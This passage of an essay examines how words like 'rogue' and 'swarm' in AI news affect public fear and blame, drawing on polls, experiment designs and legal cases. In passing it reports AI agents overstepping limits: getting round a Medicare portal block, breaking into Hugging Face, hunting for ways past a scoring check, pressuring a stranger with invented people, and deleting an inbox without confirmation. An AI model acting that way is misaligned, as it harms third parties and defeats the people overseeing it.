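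Like the Doomsday packet, these headlines differed in subject as well as wording. The results suggest that people respond to news of a danger, but cannot show whether they respond to the word "rogue" when the news stays the same.

### How to test "rogue" and "swarm"

None of these experiments isolates either word. Hou's comes closest, since the anthropomorphic packet on language models mentions the problem of stopping "a hypothetical superintelligence from going rogue", while the plain packet refers to "predictable and reliable outcomes". But the phrase occurs only once, near the end of the second of three articles, and is one of dozens of differences between the packets. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that a metaphor at the end of a report had no effect, even when the whole report was about the same subject.

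Hou's packets also explained how a technology works rather than reporting that it had attacked anyone. Most of the language that humanized AI in them was friendly or neutral, such as saying a model has "an epiphany", whereas "rogue" and "colluded" imply disobedience and bad intent. Even if readers are unaffected by the statement that a model "understands" a sentence, a headline about a rogue model might still affect them.

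A direct test would give people the same short news story about a break-in by AI agents, with different headlines and opening sentences. Four groups could read these:

| | Without "swarm" | With "swarm" |
|---|---|---|
| **Without "rogue"** | 700 AI agents exceed permissions and attack software company | Swarm of 700 AI agents exceeds permissions and attacks software company |
| **With "rogue"** | 700 AI agents go rogue and attack software company | Swarm of 700 AI agents goes rogue and attacks software company |

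A fifth group could read an understated headline, such as "Operational failure during AI test affects software company", to test whether mild wording also misleads people. A sixth group could read about something unrelated, to show how much the event itself alarms people, whatever the wording. Without that group, researchers might find that "rogue" makes no difference and wrongly conclude that the news had no effect.

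The software company and the agents' makers should probably be fictional. Many people have already read about OpenAI's "rogue" agents, so one more headline would add little. But a fictional case is less realistic, and the researchers would have to tell participants afterwards that they had made it up. The body of every version of the story should state plainly that the testers had switched off some safeguards, that there was no evidence that the agents had aims of their own, and that some agents gave work to others.

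Afterwards, everyone would answer the same questions:

- Did the agents have aims of their own?
- Did any agents direct the others?
- How much responsibility do the makers and the agents each bear? (Separate scales would allow people to blame both.)
- How worried are you about AI?
- Could people have stopped the agents?
- Are such events rare?
- Should the government require outside checks on these tests, or should companies decide for themselves?

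The first two questions can be answered from the story, so if more people get them wrong after reading "rogue" or "swarm", the word has misled them. It would be harder to say that anything had gone wrong if people answered correctly but were more worried. Asking everyone again a week later would show whether any difference lasts.

The number of readers needed depends on how small a difference is worth finding. For answers on a scale, the usual formula is:

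n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

In this formula, n is the number of people who read each wording, σ is the standard deviation of the answers and δ is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of δ. In Hou's experiment, σ for changes in fear of losing control was about 0.75, judging by the published averages and p-values. Detecting the gap of 0.12 points between the language-model packets would take about 610 people per wording. Hou and colleagues had 175 and 162, so even if the gap was real, they had about a one in three chance of a significant result.

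For a question with two answers, such as the one about outside checks, the formula uses the share of people who choose an answer in each group (p₁ and p₂):

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Judging by the crime experiments, a test might look for an effect of about four percentage points. To detect a rise in support for outside checks from 50 per cent after the plain wording to 54 per cent after "rogue", it would need about 2,440 people per wording, or 4,880 in all. The same people could also test "swarm" if half of each group read that word too, with 1,220 people reading each of the four headlines. Two more groups of that size would bring the total to about 7,300.

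Such a study is affordable. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 for a task that took 38 minutes on average. At that hourly rate, paying 7,300 people for a five-minute survey would cost about $16,000, close to the $14,850 that 900 people would have received in Hou's experiment.

With 2,440 people per wording, the margin of error is just under three percentage points, so a finding of no difference would rule out all but very small immediate effects on support for outside checks. The sample would still be too small to show whether "rogue" and "swarm" reinforce each other, because detecting an extra four-point effect from using both words together takes about four times as many people.

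## Surveys of public fear

Until someone runs such a test, opinion polls are the best evidence of how people felt about AI before and after the break-ins became news. They can show whether worry increased and what people worried about, but they are much worse at showing why.

Pollsters can measure a change in opinion only by asking the same question more than once. Our World in Data notes that long-running, comparable polls about AI are rare because most surveys record opinion only once. Very few have results from both before and after 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

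### Before and after the break-ins

The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks Americans whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44 per cent expected more harm. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that 55 per cent did in March 2026, in a survey of 1,397 adults. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, puts the figure at 53 per cent. Pessimism rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, but was no higher after two months of headlines about rogue agents that summer.

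The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the months in between. The centre, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,320 adults from 16 June to 19 July, finishing two days before OpenAI's disclosure. It had already interviewed 1,241 of them in February and March. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years went from 42 to 39 per cent, not a significant change. The survey did detect a large shift in opposition to new data centres in people's own area, which rose from 49 to 61 per cent.

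In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* calls this the highest since the question was introduced in March. But if the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error on the difference is almost four points, so there may have been no rise.

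Longer survey series show that worry can fall as well as rise. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good dropped between 2023 and 2025 and then returned to its earlier level. Australians became more worried between 2024 and 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | Worried answer | Results |
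|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, US | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Annenberg, US | AI's impact on the country will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos, US | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026), 39% (September 2026) |
| Gallup, US | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
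| Lowy Institute, Australia | The risks of AI outweigh the benefits | 52% (2024), 64% (2026) |

None of these questions is about catastrophe. An attack on a software company hardly touches most people's daily lives, so fear of something worse could grow without changing the answers to Quinnipiac's question. The polling company YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 per cent of liberals in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026. Among conservatives it barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. The comparison spans three years, so most of the rise among liberals could have come before the break-ins.

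YouGov also published two articles in September, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The second followed a week of public warnings about AI. Together, the polls suggest that Americans' overall opinion of AI barely changed over the summer, while fear of catastrophe may have grown.

### What people say they are afraid of

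Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, from before the summer, asked people to describe in their own words how AI would change things in the next five years. This avoided giving them a list of dangers, which would have partly determined their answers. The most common theme by far was lost jobs and economic hardship, mentioned by about one in five of those who answered.

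In April, King's College London (2026) asked 2,000 people in the UK whether they agreed with the statement "I am afraid of AI". Fourteen per cent strongly agreed and 27 per cent somewhat agreed, a total of 41 per cent. This is a useful baseline, although some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them.

By autumn, the AI danger that worried Americans most in one poll was close to what had already happened. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an Ipsos survey for ABC News and the Washington Post. In it, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65 per cent for the loss of many jobs and 33 per cent for human extinction. However, "AI hacking" could mean an agent acting without permission or a criminal using one.

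In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried about people using it to harm others. These results are the opposite of what one would expect if "rogue" had made the public forget the humans involved. Without the same question from June, though, nobody can tell whether the gap used to be larger.

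People can hold several images of AI at once. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody".

### The metaphors people choose themselves

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked 12,933 Americans, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" They recruited about 1,000 people a month between May 2023 and August 2024, with four months missing. After removing unusable answers, including 276 that looked as if a chatbot had written them, they had 11,790 metaphors and sorted most of them into 20 groups.

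The largest groups were tools (10 per cent), brains (10), search engines (9), assistants (8) and robots (8). Neither "rogue" nor "swarm" was among the 20. The closest was "thief", which only 57 people chose, mostly because they thought AI copied other people's work. One person in the animal group compared AI to a tame wolf that "has potential to be dangerous". The shortage of frightening metaphors is not very surprising, since the question was about how AI works and the last answers came almost two years before the break-ins.

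Over the period, people became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or a search engine. The share of human-like metaphors, measured with AnthroScore, rose by 34 per cent. Cheng and colleagues also report that the metaphors became 41 per cent warmer, meaning friendlier and more caring. This figure is less reliable, because the program that scored warmth compared each answer with lists of warm and cold words, and it rated "Shoddy thief" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold.

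People whose metaphors for AI were warm or suggested competence trusted it more and were more willing to use it. Human-like metaphors also went with more trust, though the link was weaker, and people who chose "thief" trusted AI much less. A human comparison therefore does not necessarily go with fear, because the kind of human matters. "Rogue" presumably goes with low trust, as "thief" does. The link between human-like metaphors and trust did not hold when women were compared with men, since women's metaphors were more human-like but women trusted AI less.

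The paper's summary overstates the link by saying that metaphors and the perceptions behind them "strongly predict" trust, with an *r*² of 0.21. That figure means that the statistical model accounts for 21 per cent of the differences in trust between people, but 12 of those points came from age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI. The metaphors and perceptions added the other 9. For willingness to use AI, they added 8 points out of 18.

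The study also cannot show that a metaphor changes anyone's trust. Someone who already distrusts AI may call it a thief for that reason, and Cheng and colleagues say their data cannot establish causes. They add that choosing a metaphor before answering the questions about trust may have influenced people's answers.

### The same fear in different questions

Fox News (2026) includes a standard warning with its polls that "question wording and order can influence results". In polls about AI and human extinction, this influence seems to be very large.

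In the Ipsos survey for ABC News and the Washington Post, a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction. Quinnipiac had just reported that 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September and got a result between these two. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, a total of 63 per cent.

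| Poll | Question | Broad count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |
| Public First, September 2026 | How great is the risk of AI destroying humanity? | 63% moderate or worse | 37% significant or almost certain |
| Ipsos for ABC and the Post, October 2026 | How great is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | | 33% high |

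The table paraphrases the survey questions. The results differ much less if one counts only the more worried answers, which range from 33 to 38 per cent. The larger numbers include people who are "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen. Someone who thinks there is a one per cent chance of extinction could reasonably give that answer.

None of these questions measures terror either, although the headline of Futurism's article about the Politico poll, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), implies that one did. People who see a moderate risk of something may be terrified of it or rarely think about it.

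Before the summer, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. Only 41 per cent were very or somewhat concerned, including 14 per cent who were very concerned. AI is a technology, so anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that a technology will. The gap between YouGov's 41 per cent and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent must therefore come from a real rise in fear, from naming AI, or from asking what "could potentially threaten" humanity instead of what will end it. Because the polls differ in all three ways, nobody can say how much each contributed.

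Surveys that ask people to choose from a list produce much lower figures. YouGov (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55 per cent picked nuclear war. In YouGov's results from several Western countries, only 9 to 16 per cent of people in each country picked robots or AI. That figure leaves out anyone who thinks AI is quite dangerous, but less so than war, climate change and pandemics.

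The answer options can affect a survey's results even when the question is simple. In the Ipsos survey for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll a few weeks earlier, 39 per cent saw a negative impact, 11 per cent saw a positive one, and the other half were unsure or did not answer. Half the country is unlikely to have formed an opinion in those few weeks, so the difference probably comes largely from the answer options.

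### Asking about control

The Los Angeles Times article reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. This result does not establish that fear of losing control is widespread, because the question itself introduces that idea, and people could answer "extremely important" whether they think control is completely secure or almost gone.

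Each person also has to decide what "control" means in the phrase. When Ipsos asked about a more specific loss, 62 per cent saw a high risk of people becoming unable to make their own decisions without AI, which is a form of dependence. Nearly twice as many people saw a high risk of this as of extinction.

Support is similar when the question is about companies and doesn't mention control. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Support for regulation evidently does not depend on describing AI as something that might escape human control. A pollster could test whether the word "control" adds to support by giving each version of the question to a random half of the same sample, with the same set of answers.

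Pollsters may also present results with a framing that participants did not encounter. Quinnipiac's press release begins by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" and then gives the 73 per cent figure. This makes the figure look like a response to rogue agents, although the same release shows that more people worry about human misuse.

### Why polls cannot isolate the wording

Suppose that fear of extinction did rise between June and September. The vocabulary of the headlines is only one of the things that changed:

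- agents really had broken into a company's systems, which is alarming in any words;
- people saw many more stories about it;
- in September, one Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger to humanity, another put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and the company's chief executive called for a slowdown.

The third change reached a large audience. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Public First carried out its fieldwork amid these warnings. An AI researcher's warning that AI may kill everyone can frighten people even if it doesn't use the word "rogue".

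Even if fear did not rise, the wording could still have had an effect that other changes hid. In the Annenberg survey, for example, 54 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. If many people started using AI over the summer and came to like it, their change of view could have offset any fear the headlines caused.

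Public First asked its question in six countries, and the Ukrainian outlet Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 55 and 65 per cent of respondents in each saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Newspapers in Germany, France and Spain do not normally print the English word "rogue", so that word is probably not essential to the fear. But this comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of alarming language, because German, French and Spanish have alarming words of their own.

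A better comparison would follow the readers of outlets that described the same event differently. Comparing their fear afterwards would not be enough, since the readers of a tabloid and a financial newspaper differ to begin with. Researchers would have to compare how much each group changed:

effect of wording = (change among readers of "rogue") − (change among readers of plainer words)

If worry rose from 50 to 56 per cent in the first group and from 40 to 44 per cent in the second, the estimated effect would be two percentage points. This estimate assumes that worry would have changed equally in both groups if they had read the same words. That is doubtful, because an outlet that prints "rogue" may also run more stories about the attack and choose more frightening pictures. Wire stories could reduce this problem, because many outlets carry the same Associated Press text under their own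 headlines.

The Annenberg panel is well timed for such a study but too small. Its members last answered just before OpenAI's disclosure, and researchers could interview them again and ask where they had read about the attack. But the margin of error on a change in opinion was about 3.7 points for the whole panel. For two equal groups of readers within it, the margin on the difference between their changes would be about 7.4 points, almost twice the effect that the crime experiments suggest for a single word. Reducing that margin to four points would take about 4,200 people, all of whom the researchers would have had to interview before 21 July.

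## What overstated and understated language has cost

Polls cannot separate the effect of a word from the effect of the event it describes. Another way to look for harm is to examine what happened after cases of clearly inaccurate wording. The best evidence would be a record of someone acting, or failing to act, because of the wording. Such records are rare for both alarming and reassuring words.

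### The chatbots and the drone

In June 2017, researchers at Facebook described an experiment in which two chatbots negotiated over how to divide some books, hats and balls. Each chatbot had its own point values for the items. The chatbots first learned from human negotiations and then practised with each other. When the researchers let both chatbots keep adjusting during practice, the messages drifted from English into strings like "balls have zero to me to me to me". The score depended on the deal and not on grammar, so nothing kept the messages in normal English.

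By the end of July, newspapers had turned this into a story about Facebook pulling the plug on an AI that had invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected that changing the settings of an experiment is not "shutting down AI". The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it kept one of the two programs fixed during practice and continued the research. The newspapers did have some basis for their claim about a language, because Facebook's own announcement had described the agents as developing one.

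The story led to documented corrections and fact-checks, but nobody seems to have shown that it changed a law, a budget or a research plan.

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for each missile site it destroyed, but needed permission to fire from a human operator, who sometimes refused. He said the drone killed the operator and, when the trainers deducted points for that, destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

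The story spread worldwide in early June. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. He added that nobody needed to run the simulation to see that the outcome was plausible.

Here too, the corrections are the only consequence that is easy to trace. But the 2023 retraction may also have taught people to regard this whole type of failure as a hoax. Three years later, OpenAI's agents spent days looking for ways past a check that they thought was keeping them from a score. This is roughly the drone's logic, though no weapons were involved. It seems plausible that anyone who remembers 2023 as a debunked scare story would be slower to believe a real case, but this is only an argument.

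### An apology that nobody made

The third case is better documented. In January 2026 there was an international scandal over people using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of women and girls. Several days in, Newsweek reported that Grok had apologised, and CNBC reported that Grok was fixing "lapses" in its safeguards. A subheading in The Guardian instead attributed the fixes to xAI.

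xAI had announced nothing of the kind, as Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, explains. Reuters had asked the company for comment and received its stock reply, "legacy media lies". The reporters then found a post from Grok's account that expressed deep regret and said xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues". They apparently took it for a fuller statement and put it in their story, and other outlets adapted it. But a user had asked Grok to write a "heartfelt apology", and the post was the result. Grok had no means of investigating what had happened or of knowing what xAI planned to do. Reuters later amended its story and headline.

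The false reports are documented, and they depended on treating a chatbot's output as testimony. Whether they helped xAI is less certain. Ball quotes the writer Parker Molloy, who collected the headlines and called this sort of framing "a gift to tech companies that would rather not answer for their products' failures". For a few days, readers could well have believed that the company was dealing with the problem. But the framing cannot have helped xAI much for long, because governments evidently did not regard the matter as closed. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that it took the threat of government action to bring a change of approach.

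Lawyers can make the same mistake. In a class action accusing Google of copying books to train its Gemini model, the publishers Hachette and Cengage quoted Gemini "confirming" that a novel by N. K. Jemisin was in its training data. A model normally has no access to its training data and can produce such a sentence whether or not it is true, so this is not the damaging admission it would be from a human author. Gemini also produced detailed quotations from the novel, which look like much better evidence. It is too early to say whether the "confirmation" will harm the publishers.

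### Milder words

Companies and testers also use words that make incidents sound smaller. "Misconfiguration" is the most common in security. *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn't disappear*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an adviser at the security training company KnowBe4, describes the word as "reassuringly technical", almost as if the incident were bad luck. In court the word may have the opposite effect, because a company that says it accidentally gave an agent too much access has admitted to a mistake that a more careful company might have avoided.

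The word "misconfigured" can be accurate and still leave out a lot. AISI's misconfigured tasks explain why some of its agents got stuck, but not why one of them invented people to put pressure on a stranger.

Phrases such as "unexpected behaviour" conflate three claims: that nobody intended the result, that nobody expected it, and that nobody could have foreseen it. A driver who reads a text message at the wheel does not intend or expect to crash, but anyone could have foreseen that he might. When OpenAI says that its models "took actions we did not intend", it is making only the first claim, but readers may easily assume the other two.

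"Hallucination", the usual word for a false statement by a chatbot, is odd because it overstates and understates at once. It suggests a mind that perceives things, and it also makes an error sound like a passing symptom. Brookings objects that the label covers very different faults:

- the model lacked the source material;
- the user's prompt was unclear;
- somebody had tampered with the training data;
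- the model produced plausible text that nobody verified.

The remedy also depends on the cause. If a hospital's chatbot gives wrong doses because someone has tampered with its data, the hospital needs a security investigation. If the errors have another cause, a clearer prompt might be enough. A manager who hears only that the system "hallucinated" cannot tell which is needed.

Les Leopold, in an essay for Common Dreams, calls "misalignment" a euphemism for being out of control. That seems wrong about how companies use the word. Anthropic called its three incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it evidently considered an operational failure less serious. Specialists find "misalignment" alarming, but Leopold is right that it may sound like a problem with car wheels to everyone else.

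Nobody seems to have recorded a case in which one of these words caused harm, though it could happen. For example, an engineer who reads "misconfiguration" might correct one setting and never ask why the agent acted as it did.

### The Medicare portal

The intrusion into an Australian government website looks at first like a case of mild wording doing harm. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when a Medicare statistics portal blocked its request for information. The agent got round the block and reached both public and non-public files. The portal holds aggregate figures for researchers, separately from individual medical claims. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence of access to patient records.

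Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes documents, later tabled in parliament, which show that OpenAI had a record of the event by 12 August. They date the intrusion to 19 June, the same moment in Australian time. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, about a "security vulnerability". The later steps come from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

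| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew at the start of it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | 55 | Nobody, as far as the record shows |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 | Services Australia had the email |
| 15 to 24 September | 9 | The national cyber security centre, then ministers |

The public therefore learned of the intrusion 98 days after it happened. For the first 84 of those days, OpenAI had told the Australian government nothing about it, so its wording could not have misled the government. The failure was in detecting the intrusion and then in reporting it. Australia shares the blame for the failure to detect it, because its own systems missed the intrusion too. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would look into why.

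The wording of OpenAI's email could have slowed the response after 10 September. "Security vulnerability" can also describe a weak spot in a website that nobody has exploited, so an official could have read the phrase without realising that an agent had already used the weakness. But OpenAI had also sent the email to a public mailbox, which would slow down almost any message. At most, the phrase contributed to the five days' delay before the agency alerted the cyber security centre. Albanese called the delay "way too long" and also complained about how the notice had arrived.

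Other coverage overstated the incident. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) put it at the end of a list of Australian data breaches that included the theft of health and personal information on 9.7 million customers of the insurer Medibank, although on present evidence the agent obtained no individual's records. Live Science reported that the agent had also accessed three other government systems, which sounds like three more break-ins. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had said that those contacts appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. He called the incident's overall impact "relatively minor".

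Both politicians described the agent in human terms, but at least in this case they still blamed OpenAI in the same press conference. Marles said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence", and Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Albanese also raised the matter personally with Sam Altman, and the government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation.

### "The algorithm did it"

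That is a problem for what is probably the most popular argument against "rogue", that the word lets companies escape blame. The argument is older than the summer's break-ins. At a trade fair in Barcelona in March 2026, Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, discussed an accident involving Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta. Yue had told an AI agent to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

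Crawford asked who is accountable when such things happen. She said that the past ten years had seen a lot of "accountability laundering", in which companies can say, "Well, I don't know. I mean, the algorithm did it." She was talking about technology companies in general, and not about the word "rogue". Ahmed applied her phrase to the break-ins in his August column for Fortune (2026). (Yue, incidentally, did no laundering. She said that she had made a "rookie mistake" by trying the agent on a small test inbox and then trusting it with the real one.)

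Others have made versions of the same argument:

- Brookings applies it to laws and policies, where a sentence such as "AI makes a decision" can hide the official who chose to act on a program's output.
- Higgins says that "rogue" gives companies "an out from their responsibility". He also objects to an OpenAI post stating that "AI agents in our research environment" had sent data to outside services when they shouldn't have. The post disclosed 53 cases involving images that people had uploaded.
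- Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that talk of autonomy is convenient for OpenAI twice over, because it absolves the company and makes its models look powerful.
- Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere* describes a way of talking about AI as a force that emerged by itself, so that the company, its workers and its machinery all vanish from the story.
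- A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) fears "responsibility laundering" through the law, if legislators ever grant AI systems a form of legal personhood.

These writers show that people can make this excuse, but not that it works. The best place to check is a court, where somebody has to decide who pays.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount. When he claimed the money, the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. A Canadian tribunal said this amounted to suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal ruled against the airline, writing that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

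### California's AB 316

California has since barred this excuse by law. In civil lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, AB 316, on 13 October 2025, according to BillTrack50's *CA AB316* (2025), and it took effect at the start of 2026.

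The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called the defence "theoretical" and said that it did not appear to have come up in California and would probably fail if it did. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have attempted it. Both could be right, since the firm does not limit its remark to California. Two trade groups, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, opposed the bill as premature and a threat to innovation. TechNet also feared that it would make companies liable for any harm associated with AI. The committee replied that the bill removed one defence and did not change the grounds for liability.

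The law still lets defendants present evidence on causation, on whether the harm was foreseeable, and on the fault of other people. The committee's May 2025 summary of the bill does not mention these exceptions, so legislators presumably added them or spelled them out later. The same summary said the bill sought to stop companies from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably, but the final text seems to let them try that argument.

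If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California over the July attack, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that its agents had acted on their own. It could argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape through a previously unknown flaw, and that Hugging Face's users had left their credentials on the open internet. Hugging Face could answer that OpenAI's staff had already seen the agents' messages and internet access in May.

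In such a case, "rogue" would be nearly useless to OpenAI. "Unexpected" would be much more useful because it hints at a defence that is still allowed, while "misconfiguration" could do the company real damage. People who want to hold AI companies responsible should perhaps worry more about "unexpected" than about "rogue".

AB 316's protection does not extend to criminal cases, in which prosecutors usually have to prove what somebody knew or intended. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally get into a computer without permission. As Leopold points out, nobody can prosecute software, and the company can say that it had no idea what the software would do. He wants prosecutors to test this defense in court. It may well succeed, but it would do so however the software was described, because it rests on the fact that no human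 meant to break in.

A statute also cannot stop voters, customers or journalists from drawing their own conclusions. But the experiment on AI-generated art suggests that describing a system as an agent may shift their blame towards the people who built it. The laundering argument describes a real temptation, which Air Canada gave in to, but there is no documented case of a company escaping liability because people called its product rogue.

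Companies also lose when their systems look uncontrollable. OpenAI faces a parliamentary inquiry in Australia and has said that its agents affected dozens of third parties. It also dropped the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". These losses are documented, but they resulted from what the agents did and would presumably have occurred even if the headlines had been dull. Khlaaf may still be right that a reputation for powerful models brings in money, but nobody has compared that income with the losses.

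### Do people stop listening?

Another common argument against alarming language is that people who hear too many false alarms will ignore the real one. The best evidence on this comes from tornado warnings, because American forecasters issue a great many of them and keep score. They measure a false alarm ratio:

false alarm ratio = false alarms / (false alarms + correct warnings)

The ratio is about 75 per cent, so three warnings in four come to nothing.

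*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared tornadoes in different parts of the United States. Tornadoes in areas with more false alarms killed and injured more people, even after the economists allowed for factors such as tornado strength. This is the most worrying result because it is based on casualties rather than opinions, but it is indirect, since casualty records do not show whether a victim had ignored a warning.

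Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done after a recent warning. Residents of counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to take shelter or respond in any other way. Judging by the published coefficient, the odds of acting were about 18 per cent lower for each ten-point rise in the ratio. But people had little idea what their local ratio was. About 65 per cent rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, and these ratings did not predict their behaviour. It is hard to see how people could grow tired of false alarms they hadn't noticed. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result.

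A larger study then failed to find the effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. The actual false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, the reverse of the cry-wolf effect. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, and 38 per cent said they would second-guess it. Respondents reported relief and gratitude when a tornado did not appear, and no more anger than during the warning.

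Those answers are about imagined behaviour, and people may describe themselves too favourably. The study also had less variation in false-alarm rates to compare, because about 30 per cent of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. A cry-wolf effect may exist for tornadoes, but it does not seem large or regular enough to appear in every study.

False alarms can make individuals less likely to trust later warnings. In Carnation, a small town in Washington state, a siren meant to warn of a dam failure has gone off by mistake several times. A resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. "Waiting is probably not the right decision, but I just don't trust it anymore," she said.

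American forecasters have tried to reduce false alarms since about 2012, and over the same period they have missed more tornadoes and given shorter notice of the others. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes this as a trade-off that might still save lives.

The comparison between AI news and tornado warnings is loose. A tornado warning applies to a specific place and time, gives people something definite to do, and proves right or wrong within the hour. A headline about rogue agents gives most readers nothing to do, and it is hard to tell when it has been a false alarm. The July break-in was real, so a reader who found "rogue" exaggerated would be more like someone who sheltered from a tornado that turned out weaker than forecast. A prediction that AI will permanently escape human control may never count as false, because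 its supporters can always say the danger is still to come.

### When is the louder word worth it?

Whether to risk a false alarm depends on how that risk compares with the risk of missing a real danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 companies use AI agents and 50 of them have the same weakness that agents have just exploited elsewhere. Every company sees a headline about it and decides whether to pay £10,000 for a security check. A vulnerable company that skips the check suffers a break-in.

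Forty per cent of the companies check after a plain headline, and 44 per cent check after an alarming one. The crime experiments suggest a difference of about this size for a single word. Neither headline helps companies judge whether they are vulnerable, so the percentages are the same whether or not a company is vulnerable.

| | Plain headline | Alarming headline |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable companies that skip the check | 30 | 28 |
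| Safe companies that check for nothing | 380 | 418 |
| Total loss if a break-in costs £100,000 | £6.80 million | £6.98 million |
| Total loss if a break-in costs £500,000 | £18.80 million | £18.18 million |

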